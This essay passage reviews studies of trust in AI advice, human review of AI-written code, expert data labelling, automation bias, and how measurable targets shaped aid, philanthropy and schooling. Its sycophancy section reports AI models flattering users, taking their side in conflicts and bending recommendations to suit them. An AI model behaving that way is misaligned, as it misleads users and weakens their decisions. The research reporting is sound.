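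*Me vs. the machine?* (Osborne and Bailey, 2025) asked 283 people whether they would rather get advice from a person or an AI on ten topics. They leaned toward AI only for technology and software, and their preference for a person was strongest for relationships. Yet when another group rated dating advice without knowing who wrote it, they preferred ChatGPT's advice to advice written by other online workers. A third group all read the same ChatGPT advice, and those who knew its source rated its quality lower. The drop was about a third of ChatGPT's lead in the blind comparison.

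*Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a small study of 20 students using an AI agent, also found that trust differed by task. Students trusted the agent most to make a recommendation, which took subjective judgment but which they could ignore, and least to draft an email. It makes sense that they trusted a recommendation because they could reject it, but being able to reject it offers little protection to someone who can't tell when they should.

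People may lose this distrust once they talk with a current chatbot. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants in a lottery for £97 decided how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. Everyone with an advisor knew which kind they were supposed to have. The AI was rated much more trustworthy than the human advisors. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a typical rating of the AI was higher than about 82% of the ratings of human advisors.

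The human advisors were strangers who wrote 65 words on average, while the AI wrote 525. Over a third of the people paired with a human suspected they were talking to a machine. A friend or trained counselor would be much stronger competition. The result still shows that people don't reject AI advice merely because a question has no objectively correct answer.

### Whether people follow advice, and whether it helps

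People may follow a machine's advice even if they have a low opinion of machines as advisors. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), people followed a chatbot's advice on a moral dilemma whether or not it came with an argument, although they considered the chatbot less of a moral authority than a human advisor. They did the same with advice they believed came from a human. This suggests that people facing a dilemma may welcome almost any clear recommendation, whatever they think of the advisor's other skills. However, *Tailored to you* (2026) cites conflicting evidence from a newer experiment by Landes and colleagues, in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with bad reasons.

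The largest test of personal advice comes from the UK AI Security Institute. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had most of their 2,302 participants discuss their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. A randomly chosen control group discussed hobbies instead. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the advice, while 59.5% of the control group said they had followed the suggestions they received.

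People weren't clearly more careful when more was at risk. More than 60% said they had followed advice that an AI grader classed as high-stakes, meaning it was consequential, hard to reverse or slow to carry out. The same was true of people with the most severe problems.

Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed hobbies, but the difference was gone by the follow-up. People who followed the advice reported greater well-being than those who didn't, but so did people who followed suggestions about hobbies. This may be because people who act on suggestions are more motivated to improve their lives.

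This doesn't show that the advice was bad, because well-being after three weeks is only a proxy for good advice. Someone who starts retraining as a nurse, for example, might feel worse for a year and be glad of it later. It also doesn't show that chatbots are safe, because the researchers filtered out harmful replies before participants saw them and each person had only one conversation. Participants also reported their own behavior, and some may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

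Maier and colleagues measured a decision instead, and found no clear effect. People gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, but these differences could be due to chance. Both studies' results could be true if chatbots often recommend roughly what people already planned to do. For example, someone who already planned to call her sister could truthfully say she followed a chatbot's advice to do so.

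Neither study examined why people trusted the AI. Luettgau and colleagues did find that experienced chatbot users were more likely to follow its advice. That would be expected if they had seen chatbots succeed at other tasks and carried that trust over to advice. But people who are inclined to trust chatbots probably also use them more.

### Advice that agrees with the person asking

Flattery can also lead people to trust an AI's advice, regardless of its record in mathematics. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), people discussed a personal conflict with either a sycophantic model, which tended to take their side, or a less agreeable one. Those who used the sycophantic model were less willing to repair the conflict, possibly in part because its replies mentioned the other person less often. Yet they trusted it more,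 rated its answers higher and were more likely to say they would use it again. Stanford University (2026), where the researchers work, adds that users became more convinced that they were right.

Cheng and colleagues also reported that models flatter people more than other humans do. Maier and colleagues object that the human replies in that comparison came mostly from Reddit, where people expect to argue. The objection doesn't apply to the experiments, which compared one model with another. A gap also appeared in Maier and colleagues' own live conversations, where the AI affirmed what the person wanted to do 87% of the time, compared with 47% for human advisors. Neither kind of advisor openly challenged people more than 3% of the time.

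The donations show how a model adapts its advice to the user. When the researchers asked ChatGPT-5.5 directly how to divide the £97, it gave everything to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, the amounts it suggested averaged £36.70, close to the £35.90 that human advisors suggested. A user may admire the model's reasoning without realizing how far it has adjusted its recommendation to suit them. Users also can't easily tell flattery from respect for their priorities, which is part of good advice. Few people would want a chatbot that told everyone to give away all their winnings. People in the study who felt that their advisor agreed with them also tended to see the advisor as less manipulative.

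### Why mistaken trust can last

People who trust an AI too much with code soon find out, because they can run what it writes. Suppose a man thinks a model is right 80% of the time, when it is right only half the time. He asks it for 20 small programs, runs them, sees 10 fail and lowers his estimate. He then asks for 20 pieces of advice. Again 10 are bad, but he discovers only one of them. If he assumes the rest were fine, he will conclude that the model gives good advice 95% of the time, which is higher than the 80% he started with.

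People learn slowly even from good feedback. Participants in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues saw the right answer after every attempt but changed their estimates only about half as much as they should have. Other studies suggest that people's impressions depend heavily on what they expected. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) found that users' ratings of models reflect the pitch rather than the product. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), a small study, people who were more comfortable delegating to AI ended up more confident in their work, though it was no better than other participants' work.

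General trust seems to matter more where people can't judge results for themselves. In Michel and Siegrist's survey, differences in trust explained 25% of the variation in how much people wanted AI to be involved in a group of mostly expert tasks, such as diagnosis and investing, but only 6% for songs and novels.

People can recognize some bad advice. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents mistakes made by a real parenting chatbot. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, an answer about where to install the seat and an answer about baby food are equally useless, but the second looks much stranger. Stranger answers reduced parents' confidence in the chatbot 80% more than equally useless answers that seemed more reasonable. Afterward, 39% of parents who had seen strange mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of those who had seen more reasonable ones.

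Parents were therefore reacting to how odd a mistake looked, which is a poor guide to how much harm it could do. Most of this chatbot's answers were useful, so mixing up car seats and baby food may drive away users it could have helped. A chatbot that gives a sensible-sounding but wrong answer about a baby's fever may keep its users' trust.

Biswas and colleagues suggest showing users how reliable a system is at each kind of task. A developer could do this for algebra by publishing the share of problems the system gets right, but nobody has a comparable number for marriage advice.

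## Whether people can remain good judges of AI work

Many people expect that as AI takes over checkable work, humans will move to setting its goals and judging its results. A programmer, for example, would spend less time writing code and more time deciding what to build and whether the result is good enough. People in this role need enough time to check what AI produces and enough skill to notice when it is wrong. Programming is the best example of how this might go, because AI has changed programmers' work more than almost anyone else's.

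### Twice the code, thinner review

Programmers submit finished changes to a program as pull requests, which a colleague normally reads before they are added. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief told them in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of pull requests they submitted. They reached that target in April 2026, when the average active developer submitted 44.3, compared with 21.2 a month in early 2025. AI probably explains only part of the increase, since the researchers' main estimate is that it raised each developer's output by 46%.

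The company's total number of changes grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. AI reviewers went from covering about 19% of changes to 84%. Applying the human shares to the growth in volume gives roughly this:

| | Before | After |
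|---|---|---|
| All changes | 100 | 310 |
| A person commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |

Reviewers commented on more changes than before, but about nine times as many changes went in without any human review.

This doesn't seem to have let in a lot of bad code, since the share of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly. Perhaps human reviewers had rarely caught anything that tests and AI reviewers would miss. But reversals are only a proxy for quality, and He and colleagues warn that they don't capture defects, outages or code that is hard to maintain. A security hole can also go unnoticed for years. The study therefore shows that a company can get around the review bottleneck without a sudden drop in quality, but not that human review was unnecessary.

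Other data suggest that review is under strain. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites figures from Faros AI, which sells tools for tracking engineering teams. In 2025, teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, but review took 91% longer. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organizations that work on AI and found that human review generally declined as signs of automation increased. AI-written changes got less review than others, but the gap disappeared after adjusting for who contributed them, so some of it may come from how particular developers work.

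### Much more code, slightly more software

Even code that passes review may never reach a user. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. AI tools raised the number of commits (saved batches of changes) by up to 180%, but the number of projects developers worked on rose by 50% and releases of finished software by only 30%.

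The gap between the 180% rise in commits and the 30% rise in releases is slightly misleading. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not estimate how fully autonomous agents affect releases, because those agents can't release software themselves. Without them, commits rose about 140%, which is still far above 30%.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the human work that comes after coding, such as reviewing, testing and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows, which means extra code is a poor replacement for that effort. At that elasticity, if a stage of production depended equally on code and human effort, 140% more code with the same effort would raise output by about 23%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

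Reviewers may not be the whole bottleneck. More new apps appeared in most of the app stores the researchers studied, but people's total use of new apps didn't rise, and a growing share of new apps found almost no audience. Some developers may have chosen to build software that nobody needed, and faster review wouldn't help them.

### Experts who grade AI

AI developers already pay professionals to write rubrics and grade AI answers in fields such as finance and advertising. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs and recent graduates with advanced degrees.

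The journalist Josh Dzieza spoke with dozens of these workers for The Verge. According to Longreads, one screenwriter called the work "the gig economy to the very extreme". A Chinese version of the investigation, *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), describes Katya, a former journalist who had moved into content marketing and lost work to AI. The data company Mercor hired her for a project on which each task took hours. Several hundred people were writing questions that users might ask a chatbot, along with an ideal answer to each question and a detailed list of what made that answer ideal.

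Katya had to install monitoring software, and nobody told her whose model she was training. She liked the work and had begun saving for an apartment. The project was suspended two days after she started, and a supervisor later announced that it was over. She would have earned $720 for two eight-hour days at $45 an hour, the lowest rate in the advertisement that led her to Mercor.

Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Malone (2026), in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs*, reports rates of $100 an hour or more, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour. But in early December, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* listed typical advertised rates for law, medicine and finance that ranged from $24 an hour on one platform to $300 on another.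 Advertised rates are also a poor guide to yearly income, because a project can end within days.

This market partly supports the economists who expect judgment to become more valuable, since developers are willing to pay for it, although developers are buying it so that they will need less of it later.

### Training a replacement

Catalini and colleagues call this problem the Codifier's Curse. In their model, the knowledge available to AI grows partly through research and partly because computers record what experts do:

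knowledge captured = capture rate × time experts spend using their judgment

When a lawyer corrects a contract written by AI, the correction can become a training example. Corrections to more unusual problems are more valuable for training because they cover cases that the AI couldn't handle before. Experts therefore keep reducing the number of hard cases that make them worth hiring.

Experts could refuse to take part, but one refusal would achieve little. Suppose 1,000 tax advisers can each earn $10,000 by writing rubrics, and the resulting AI will eventually cost each of them $50,000 in lost fees. They would all be better off if they all refused. But an adviser who refuses alone gives up $10,000 and still loses the fees, because the other 999 can supply the same knowledge.

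How far this goes depends on how quickly new problems appear. Tax law changes every year, so an adviser who has explained last year's rules still knows something useful about this year's. Refusing to write rubrics may also protect experts less than they hope. Gunjal and colleagues found that physicians' rubrics worked no better than ones a model had written from good reference answers. Ordinary letters, reports and contracts contain plenty of good answers, so a firm could train AI on its experts' past work without asking them to grade anything.

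### How beginners become experts

Catalini and colleagues also worry about where the next generation of experts will come from. Beginners have usually learned by doing simple work for people who know more, and AI is now taking over much of that work. The researchers call this the Missing Junior Loop, and describe it with an equation:

growth in experience = learning rate × study^γ × practice^(1−γ) − experience lost over time

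Practice includes routine and simulated work, but unrealistic simulations count for less. The number γ is between 0 and 1 and is higher in fields that people can learn mainly from books.

Suppose γ is 0.3, and AI takes over three quarters of the routine work that juniors used to do. If juniors study as much as before, they gain experience at only 38% of the old rate, and the profession's total experience eventually settles at 38% of its old level. To make up for this with study alone, they would have to study 25 times as much. If they instead replaced the lost hours with simulations half as useful as real work, they would gain experience at 72% of the old rate.

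These numbers depend on the assumption that all routine work is equally instructive. A junior lawyer may learn a lot from the first ten leases and almost nothing from the two hundredth. The equation also leaves out what people learn by checking AI's work.

Some evidence supports this worry. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin reported an Anthropic experiment in early 2026 in which 52 mostly junior programmers learned to use an unfamiliar code library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterward, compared with 67% for those without one. But assistant users who asked for explanations tended to do better than those who had it write the code, so how beginners use AI may matter as much as whether they use it. The experiment covered only one short session, so it can't show what happens over a career.

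Experience also seems to help people benefit from AI. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study of about 160,000 programmers in which the less experienced used AI most, but only the experienced became more productive. But a study by He and colleagues found similar gains at most levels of seniority, so the effect of experience may depend on the company or the quality of the tools.

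### Fewer jobs for beginners

If AI is replacing junior work, fewer young people should be getting jobs in the occupations most exposed to AI. Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, reports that employment among younger workers in those occupations has fallen by about 16%. In a slide in *Execution is becoming cheap, trust is not*, Wu (2026), one of Catalini's co-authors, describes the same number as a fall in relative hiring.

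The figure comes from research by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen on American payroll records, and it compares the employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations with that in less exposed ones. If the number of young workers in less exposed occupations had grown from 100 to 110, a relative fall of 16% would mean that the number in exposed occupations went from 100 to about 92. Employment of older workers in the exposed occupations did not fall relative to less exposed ones, which is what you would expect if AI were mainly replacing beginners.

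But the fall began in late 2022, when American interest rates were rising quickly and technology companies were recovering from a pandemic hiring spree. Companies that want to cut costs often stop hiring beginners first. These explanations probably don't explain the whole fall, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar pattern outside technology companies and after allowing for changes that affected a whole firm.

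AI could also reduce junior hiring without doing any junior work. If applicants use it to write their cover letters and complete their coding tests, employers will find it harder to tell who is good, and may prefer people with a track record.

Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini compared American firms that had adopted generative AI with firms that hadn't. Junior employment fell at the adopters relative to the others, mainly because they hired fewer people, but the adopters may also have differed from the other firms in other ways. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that chatbots had almost no effect on pay or working hours in exposed occupations.

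Together, these studies make it likely that AI has cost some young Americans a first job, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Their data stop in 2025 or earlier, before agents became as capable as they are now. They also can't show a shortage of experts yet, because someone who missed a first job at 23 might not have become a senior colleague until their mid-thirties.

### How well people check machines

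Even experts check less carefully when a machine has already given them an answer, a tendency known as automation bias. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
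|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| A lot | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to radiologists' accuracy when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to get the right answer, but they still failed more than half the time. A hospital that looked only at cases where the suggestion was right would miss this difference and might conclude that it could save money by hiring beginners.

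People trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors who had taken a course on AI six cases to diagnose, along with recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether the doctors given flawed recommendations would have done better alone.

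People also miss things more often when they are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered images for a tool, much as airport staff search luggage for weapons. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. As AI makes fewer mistakes, people could therefore become more likely to miss the ones that remain.

Better AI would still help overall. If 500 of 1,000 documents contained a mistake and checkers missed 7% of them, 35 mistakes would reach the public. If a better AI made a mistake in only 10 documents and checkers missed 30%, 3 would. The AI's mistakes would fall by a factor of 50, but those reaching the public would fall by a factor of only about 12.

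People may also lose skills they already have. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced AI to help spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, these doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centers introduced it and 22.4% afterward. The researchers didn't assign patients at random, so differences between the patients could explain some of the fall.

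### Using AI to help people check

AI can also make people better at checking. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, an AI sorted mammograms by risk. Most were then read by one radiologist instead of the usual two, while the riskiest still got two. Radiologists found 29% more cancers than under the usual system, with 44% fewer readings. This trial shows that a well-designed system can more than make up for automation bias.

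The Swedish researchers could establish this because biopsies show which women have cancer. A firm that uses one AI to check retirement plans written by another would have to wait decades for similar evidence.

Programmers are already trying AI-assisted checking. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of the developers surveyed used AI to understand changes they were reviewing, and a quarter used it to decide which parts of a change to focus on. The results don't suggest that AI review eliminates the difficulty of handling so many changes. The tools may still help, since developers who struggle with a large volume may be more likely to use them. In a 2024 OpenAI experiment, people who reviewed code with help from a model trained to criticize it did better than unaided reviewers 60% of the time.

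Simulations could replace some of the practice that beginners lose. Pilots already rehearse engine failures that most will never face in the air, and a software company could have juniors hunt for bugs it had planted in AI-written code. Wu recommends supervised apprenticeships in checking AI's work. Planted mistakes would also keep experienced people alert if a company mixed them into normal work and told people which ones they had missed.

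Simulated practice works best when somebody knows the right answer. A company can plant a bug in its code and see who finds it, but it can't do the same with a decision to enter a new market, because even its best people may disagree about what the mistake was. The practice is therefore likely to help most with checkable work, even though people need it more for work that is hard to check.

### When checking takes as long as doing

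As Wei argues, checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. If that were true of most work, people could supervise far more of it than they could do themselves.

People don't always make even the easy checks. In 2023, a judge fined two New York lawyers who had filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented, although a quick search would have shown that the cases didn't exist. Other checks are hard. Suppose a lawyer asks an AI to go through 900 pages of medical records and list every time a patient complained of chest pain. The AI lists 14 complaints with page numbers, and the lawyer confirms them all in half an hour. But the case may depend on whether the AI missed a fifteenth. To find out, the lawyer has to read all 900 pages, which takes 30 hours at two minutes a page, about as long as making the list from scratch.

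Reading a random sample wouldn't help much. If the AI missed a single complaint, a lawyer who read 90 of the pages would have a 10% chance of finding it. Having a second AI search the records would help if it tended to miss different complaints. Without such a check, the lawyer can save time only by trusting the first AI's list.

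## What measurable targets did to aid, philanthropy and schools

If AI developers put most of their effort into checkable tasks, work that relies on judgment may lose out. Aid agencies, foundations and schools have faced a similar choice, because they could count only some of the results they cared about. Their records offer a way to test whether rewarding the results that can be counted harms the others.

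### A teacher with two tasks

The standard model of this problem comes from economics. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) describes a teacher whose pay depends on students' test scores. The tests cover basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking. A bonus for high scores may make the teacher work harder, but it also shifts the teacher's effort toward the skills that are tested.

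Suppose a teacher on a fixed salary spends 20 hours a week on basic skills and 20 on creative thinking. An hour of the first is worth 1 point to the students and an hour of the second is worth 3. A bonus then leads the teacher to spend 6 more hours on basic skills. Whether the students gain depends on what those hours do to the other task:

| | Hours on basic skills | Hours on creative thinking | Value to students |
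|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| Each extra hour displaces half an hour of creative thinking | 26 | 17 | 77 |
| Extra hours have no effect on creative thinking | 26 | 20 | 86 |
| Each extra hour adds half an hour of creative thinking | 26 | 23 | 95 |

The third case might arise if students who read fluently are easier to teach to think. In the model, if test scores are perfectly reliable, the best bonus for an hour of basic skills is

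value of that hour − (value of an hour of creative thinking × hours of it displaced)

That gives 1 − 3 × 0.5, or −0.5, when the tasks compete, so the school should pay no bonus. It gives 1 when the tasks are independent and 2.5 when they help each other. The best bonus is smaller when scores are unreliable, because the teacher's pay then depends partly on luck.

In the most extreme version, the teacher doesn't mind how the hours are divided, so any bonus, however small, leads the teacher to spend all of them on the tested skills. A fixed salary is then best even if the tests are perfect. This holds only if the tasks compete for the same effort, the school can't measure one of them, that task matters a great deal, and the teacher is willing to do some of it without a bonus. As a remedy, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving the measured and unmeasured tasks to different people.

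### Vaccines and constitutions

Andrew Natsios ran the US Agency for International Development (USAID), then the government's main aid agency, from 2001 to 2006. In *The Clash of the Counter-bureaucracy and Development* (2010), he argued that the aid programs that are easiest to measure do the least to transform a country. An agency can count vaccinations within weeks, but it may take decades to learn whether a country has a competent health ministry. Natsios asks how anyone could have measured the results of the convention that wrote the US Constitution in 1787.

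He thinks auditors, budget officials and congressional committees pushed USAID toward work it could count. Health programs grew from about 6% of American foreign aid in 1995 to nearly 30% in 2008. Scholarships for officials and civic leaders from poor countries, which USAID staff considered their most successful program, fell from 17,000 or 18,000 a year in the 1980s to fewer than 1,000.

The rise in health's share of aid is limited evidence of crowding out, because spending on everything else can grow at the same time. If a budget of $100 doubles and health's share rises from 6% to 30%, other spending still grows from $94 to $140. Natsios also mentions political reasons for the shift. No one lobbies against fighting disease, while American farm groups oppose helping foreign farmers and powerful people in poor countries resist government reforms. The fall in scholarships is better evidence,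 because their number fell and not just their share of the budget. The link between that fall and demands for measurement is Natsios's own judgment.

His best evidence that aid for democracy works is a study of 20 years of USAID's democracy programs, which the agency commissioned while he was in charge. It found that the programs had raised countries' scores on two standard indexes of democracy. Some of the effect appeared only after the funding had ended, so the work could be measured, but not as soon as the auditors wanted.

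### When field staff decide

The political scientist Dan Honig tested a related idea with much more data. In his 2018 book *Navigation by Judgment*, he examines when aid agencies should let field staff make decisions instead of managing them with targets. In *When Reporting Undermines Performance*, Honig (2019) analyzed over 9,000 projects by nine agencies, with each project rated for success on a six-point scale. He scored the agencies' autonomy using surveys of how they worked, and compared how their project ratings differed between stable and unstable countries.

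All the agencies did worse in less stable countries. The predicted rating for the agency with the least autonomy was more than half a point lower in a country about as stable as Nigeria than in one about as stable as Armenia, while the rating for the agency with the most autonomy was only about 0.06 lower. Honig (2019), in *The Power of Letting Go*, adds that hard-to-measure work drives this difference. Giving field staff freedom helped with work such as improving the management of a transport system, but not clearly with building roads. He supports targets for roads and vaccines.

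The agencies often rated their own projects, but the pattern held when Honig accounted for who did the rating. With only nine agencies, though, some other difference between the freer agencies and the rest could explain the result. The method also can't show that one agency did better than another in the same country, because each had its own standard of success.

Honig compared two aid projects meant to improve local government in South Africa in the mid-2000s. USAID sent trainers to hold sessions and counted who came. Britain's aid department placed advisers in town governments for two or three years and let them set their own goals. USAID met its targets, but little changed. One town manager whose staff had received both training and an adviser from USAID didn't remember the agency. The British project had some success, and the South African government used it as a model. But an adviser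 who stays for years also provides far more help than a visiting trainer, so the targets may not explain the whole difference.

*Choices, choices*, a blog post from the International Growth Centre, points out that Honig's advice assumes motivated staff. Holmstrom and Milgrom's case for a fixed salary depends on a similar assumption. If staff don't care about the work, removing targets could lead them to do less of it.

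### Chickens, cash and economic growth

Measurability can also affect which questions researchers ask. In a randomized trial, researchers use a lottery to decide who gets a program, then compare the people who got it with those who didn't. Without a lottery, the families who join a program may be more ambitious than those who don't, and could have done better anyway. The economist Abhijit Banerjee, who shared a Nobel Prize in 2019 for this work, called such trials "the simplest and best way of assessing the impact of a program".

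Defenders of randomized trials can point to useful results. Banerjee and colleagues tested a program that gave very poor families in six countries livestock or other assets, some cash and training. Families were still better off a year after the help ended. Trials also need few assumptions. Deaton and Cartwright agree in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials* (2018) that this helps persuade people who distrust the researchers.

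But Deaton, an economist, and Cartwright, a philosopher, think that science should build on earlier knowledge and find out why something works, and that trials can do this only in combination with other methods. Ravallion (2020) gives an example from Kenya in *Should the Randomistas (Continue to) Rule?* In one trial, children learned more from extra teachers on short-term contracts than from regular teachers. A later trial found gains when a charity ran the scheme but not when the government did, so the first trial had measured an effect correctly without showing what caused it.

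Trials can also mislead by chance. In Denmark, researchers randomly divided 860 elderly people into two groups and did nothing to either. After 18 months, the groups' death rates differed by an amount that would occur by chance less than once in 300 such trials.

The economist Lant Pritchett has a more basic objection. When Bill Gates promoted chickens as a way out of poverty in Africa, another economist, Chris Blattman, replied that cash might work better and called a large trial comparing the two "the best investment we could make to fight world poverty". In *Randomizing Development*, Pritchett (2019) considers this claim madness, because countries escape poverty mainly through economic growth and better government, which researchers cannot assign at random.

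He estimates that in a typical very poor country, about 72% of people live on less than $1.90 a day. If the country were unusually good at keeping poverty low for its level of consumption, the figure would be about 69%. If consumption had instead grown 2 percentage points faster each year for 20 years, it would be about 36%. Advice that produced such growth in only one country out of ten would therefore reduce poverty by about 3.6 points on average across the ten, roughly as much as making all ten unusually good at keeping poverty low.

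Defenders of trials mostly accept that growth matters more. According to Pritchett, they reply that research has almost no influence on growth, so a small but reliable gain from a better program is worth more. He answers that China, India and Vietnam changed their policies partly because of economic evidence and then grew quickly. But he also admits that reforms economists recommended were followed by lost decades in Latin America and depressions in some formerly communist countries. The one-in-ten success rate is his own illustration, and his argument depends largely on whether the real rate is close to it.

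Ravallion also criticizes the preference for trials and shows how it can change what researchers study. A tax on cutting down trees might protect forests, but researchers can't easily randomize a tax. In Uganda, they tested paying forest owners to leave their trees standing. Trials made up 93% of published evaluations of health programs in developing countries, but under a third of those in agriculture, energy and transport.

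However, his figures don't show that trials reduced the total amount of other research. Published evaluations rose from about 9 a year before 2000 to about 271 a year from 2000 to 2015, and roughly 40% of the later ones, or 108 a year, were not randomized. The early count probably missed some studies, but it seems unlikely to have missed enough to hide a fall in non-randomized evaluations. Trials also made up only about 10% of papers in development economics. It is more plausible that trials crowded out other methods inside particular institutions. At the World Bank, the share of new evaluations that used randomization rose from 19% before 2005 to over 80% from 2007 to 2010.

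Ogden (2020) argues in *RCTs in Development Economics, Their Critics and Their Evolution* that researchers seldom answered their critics directly but steadily changed their methods in response to some of the criticism.

### Grants that will probably fail

Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the best ways to help others, has faced the same criticism. Its early favorites included charities that distribute malaria nets, whose benefits researchers had measured in trials. In 2015 the political scientist Emily Clough argued that such trials can miss political effects. If a charity opens good clinics, for example, families may stop pressing the government to improve its own. People within the movement made similar arguments. In 2020 John Halstead and Hauke Hillebrandt used Pritchett's argument to urge effective altruists to pay more attention to economic growth.

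By then, one of the movement's largest funders had defended a different approach. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, distributes money mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In a 2016 essay on "hits-based giving", its co-founder Holden Karnofsky wrote that it was willing to fund projects with a more than 90% chance of failure if success would do enough good. Suppose a funder makes ten grants of $1 million, each with a 10% chance of doing 20 times as much good as a safe grant of the same size. On average, nine will fail, but the ten together will do twice as much good as ten safe grants.

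Karnofsky's examples included the agricultural research behind the Green Revolution, which greatly increased harvests in poor countries, and Katharine McCormick's funding of the contraceptive pill. These examples show that a single grant can matter enormously, but they don't show how many similar grants failed.

This approach makes it hard to tell good judgment from bad. A funder whose grants each have a 10% chance of success will have no successes in ten attempts about 35% of the time, compared with about 82% for a funder whose grants each have a 2% chance. Ten failures are therefore fairly weak evidence that a funder is the second kind.

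Open Philanthropy made many grants whose results would be hard to measure. In 2017 it committed $30 million to OpenAI and $17.5 million to research on genetically altering mosquitoes so that they can't spread malaria. It also funded campaigns to allow more housing and to improve the lives of farm animals. People still disagree about whether the OpenAI grant did good or harm.

Open Philanthropy also kept funding measurable work. In 2021 it set aside $300 million for charities recommended by GiveWell, which relies heavily on trials. Karnofsky had argued for dividing the budget among different views of what matters most, so that different kinds of giving wouldn't have to compete on a single scale. This resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to separate measured tasks from unmeasured ones. The charge of bias toward the measurable therefore fits effective altruism's early charity recommendations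 better than it fits Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder.

### What schools cut, and what improved

American schools provide a more direct test of Holmstrom and Milgrom's example. The No Child Left Behind Act, which became law in 2002, required states to test students in reading and mathematics every year from third to eighth grade and once in high school. Schools that received certain federal funds and repeatedly missed their targets faced penalties.

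Schools moved time toward the tested subjects. In a survey the Center on Education Policy published in 2007, 62% of school districts said they had increased time for reading or mathematics in elementary schools, and 44% said they had cut time from other subjects or activities, such as science, social studies, art and recess. Those cuts averaged about half an hour a day. The districts reported these changes themselves, but Thomas Dee, Brian Jacob and Nathaniel Schwartz later found a similar shift by comparing states that already had test-based accountability systems with states that didn't.

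Using the same kind of comparison, Dee and Jacob found that the law also raised fourth graders' mathematics scores by about 0.23 standard deviations by 2007, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. They measured this with a national exam that carried no penalties for schools, so teachers had little reason to drill students for it. Dee and Jacob found no clear improvement in reading, even though many schools had given it more time.

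Some schools raised their scores without teaching more. Chicago introduced penalties for low scores in the 1990s, and Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt estimated that teachers or administrators cheated in at least 4% to 5% of the city's elementary classrooms each year.

Students didn't always learn less of a subject when schools spent less time on it. Marcus Winters and colleagues found that students in Florida schools that received an F under the state's grading system improved in reading and mathematics, and also in science, which didn't count toward the grade at the time. Nationally, fourth graders scored slightly higher in American history and geography in 2010 than in 2001. Many other things changed over those years, but scores may have risen partly because children who read better can learn more from a history book. In that case, reading and history lessons would compete for time, but each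 could help students with the other.

The long-term effects on students depended on how their schools responded. David Deming and colleagues followed Texas students from the 1990s, when the state had a similar system. At schools in danger of the lowest rating, students became more likely to finish college and earned more at age 25. Schools trying to reach a higher rating tended to move low-scoring students into special education, which exempted them from the tests, and those students later earned less.

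Congress replaced No Child Left Behind in 2015 and required states to include at least one measure of school quality besides test scores and graduation rates. This counts somewhat against Christiano's fear that societies will become unable to fix the flawed measures they rely on, though the correction took 13 years. Most states chose to measure how many students were often absent, which is also easy to count.

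### How far the precedent carries

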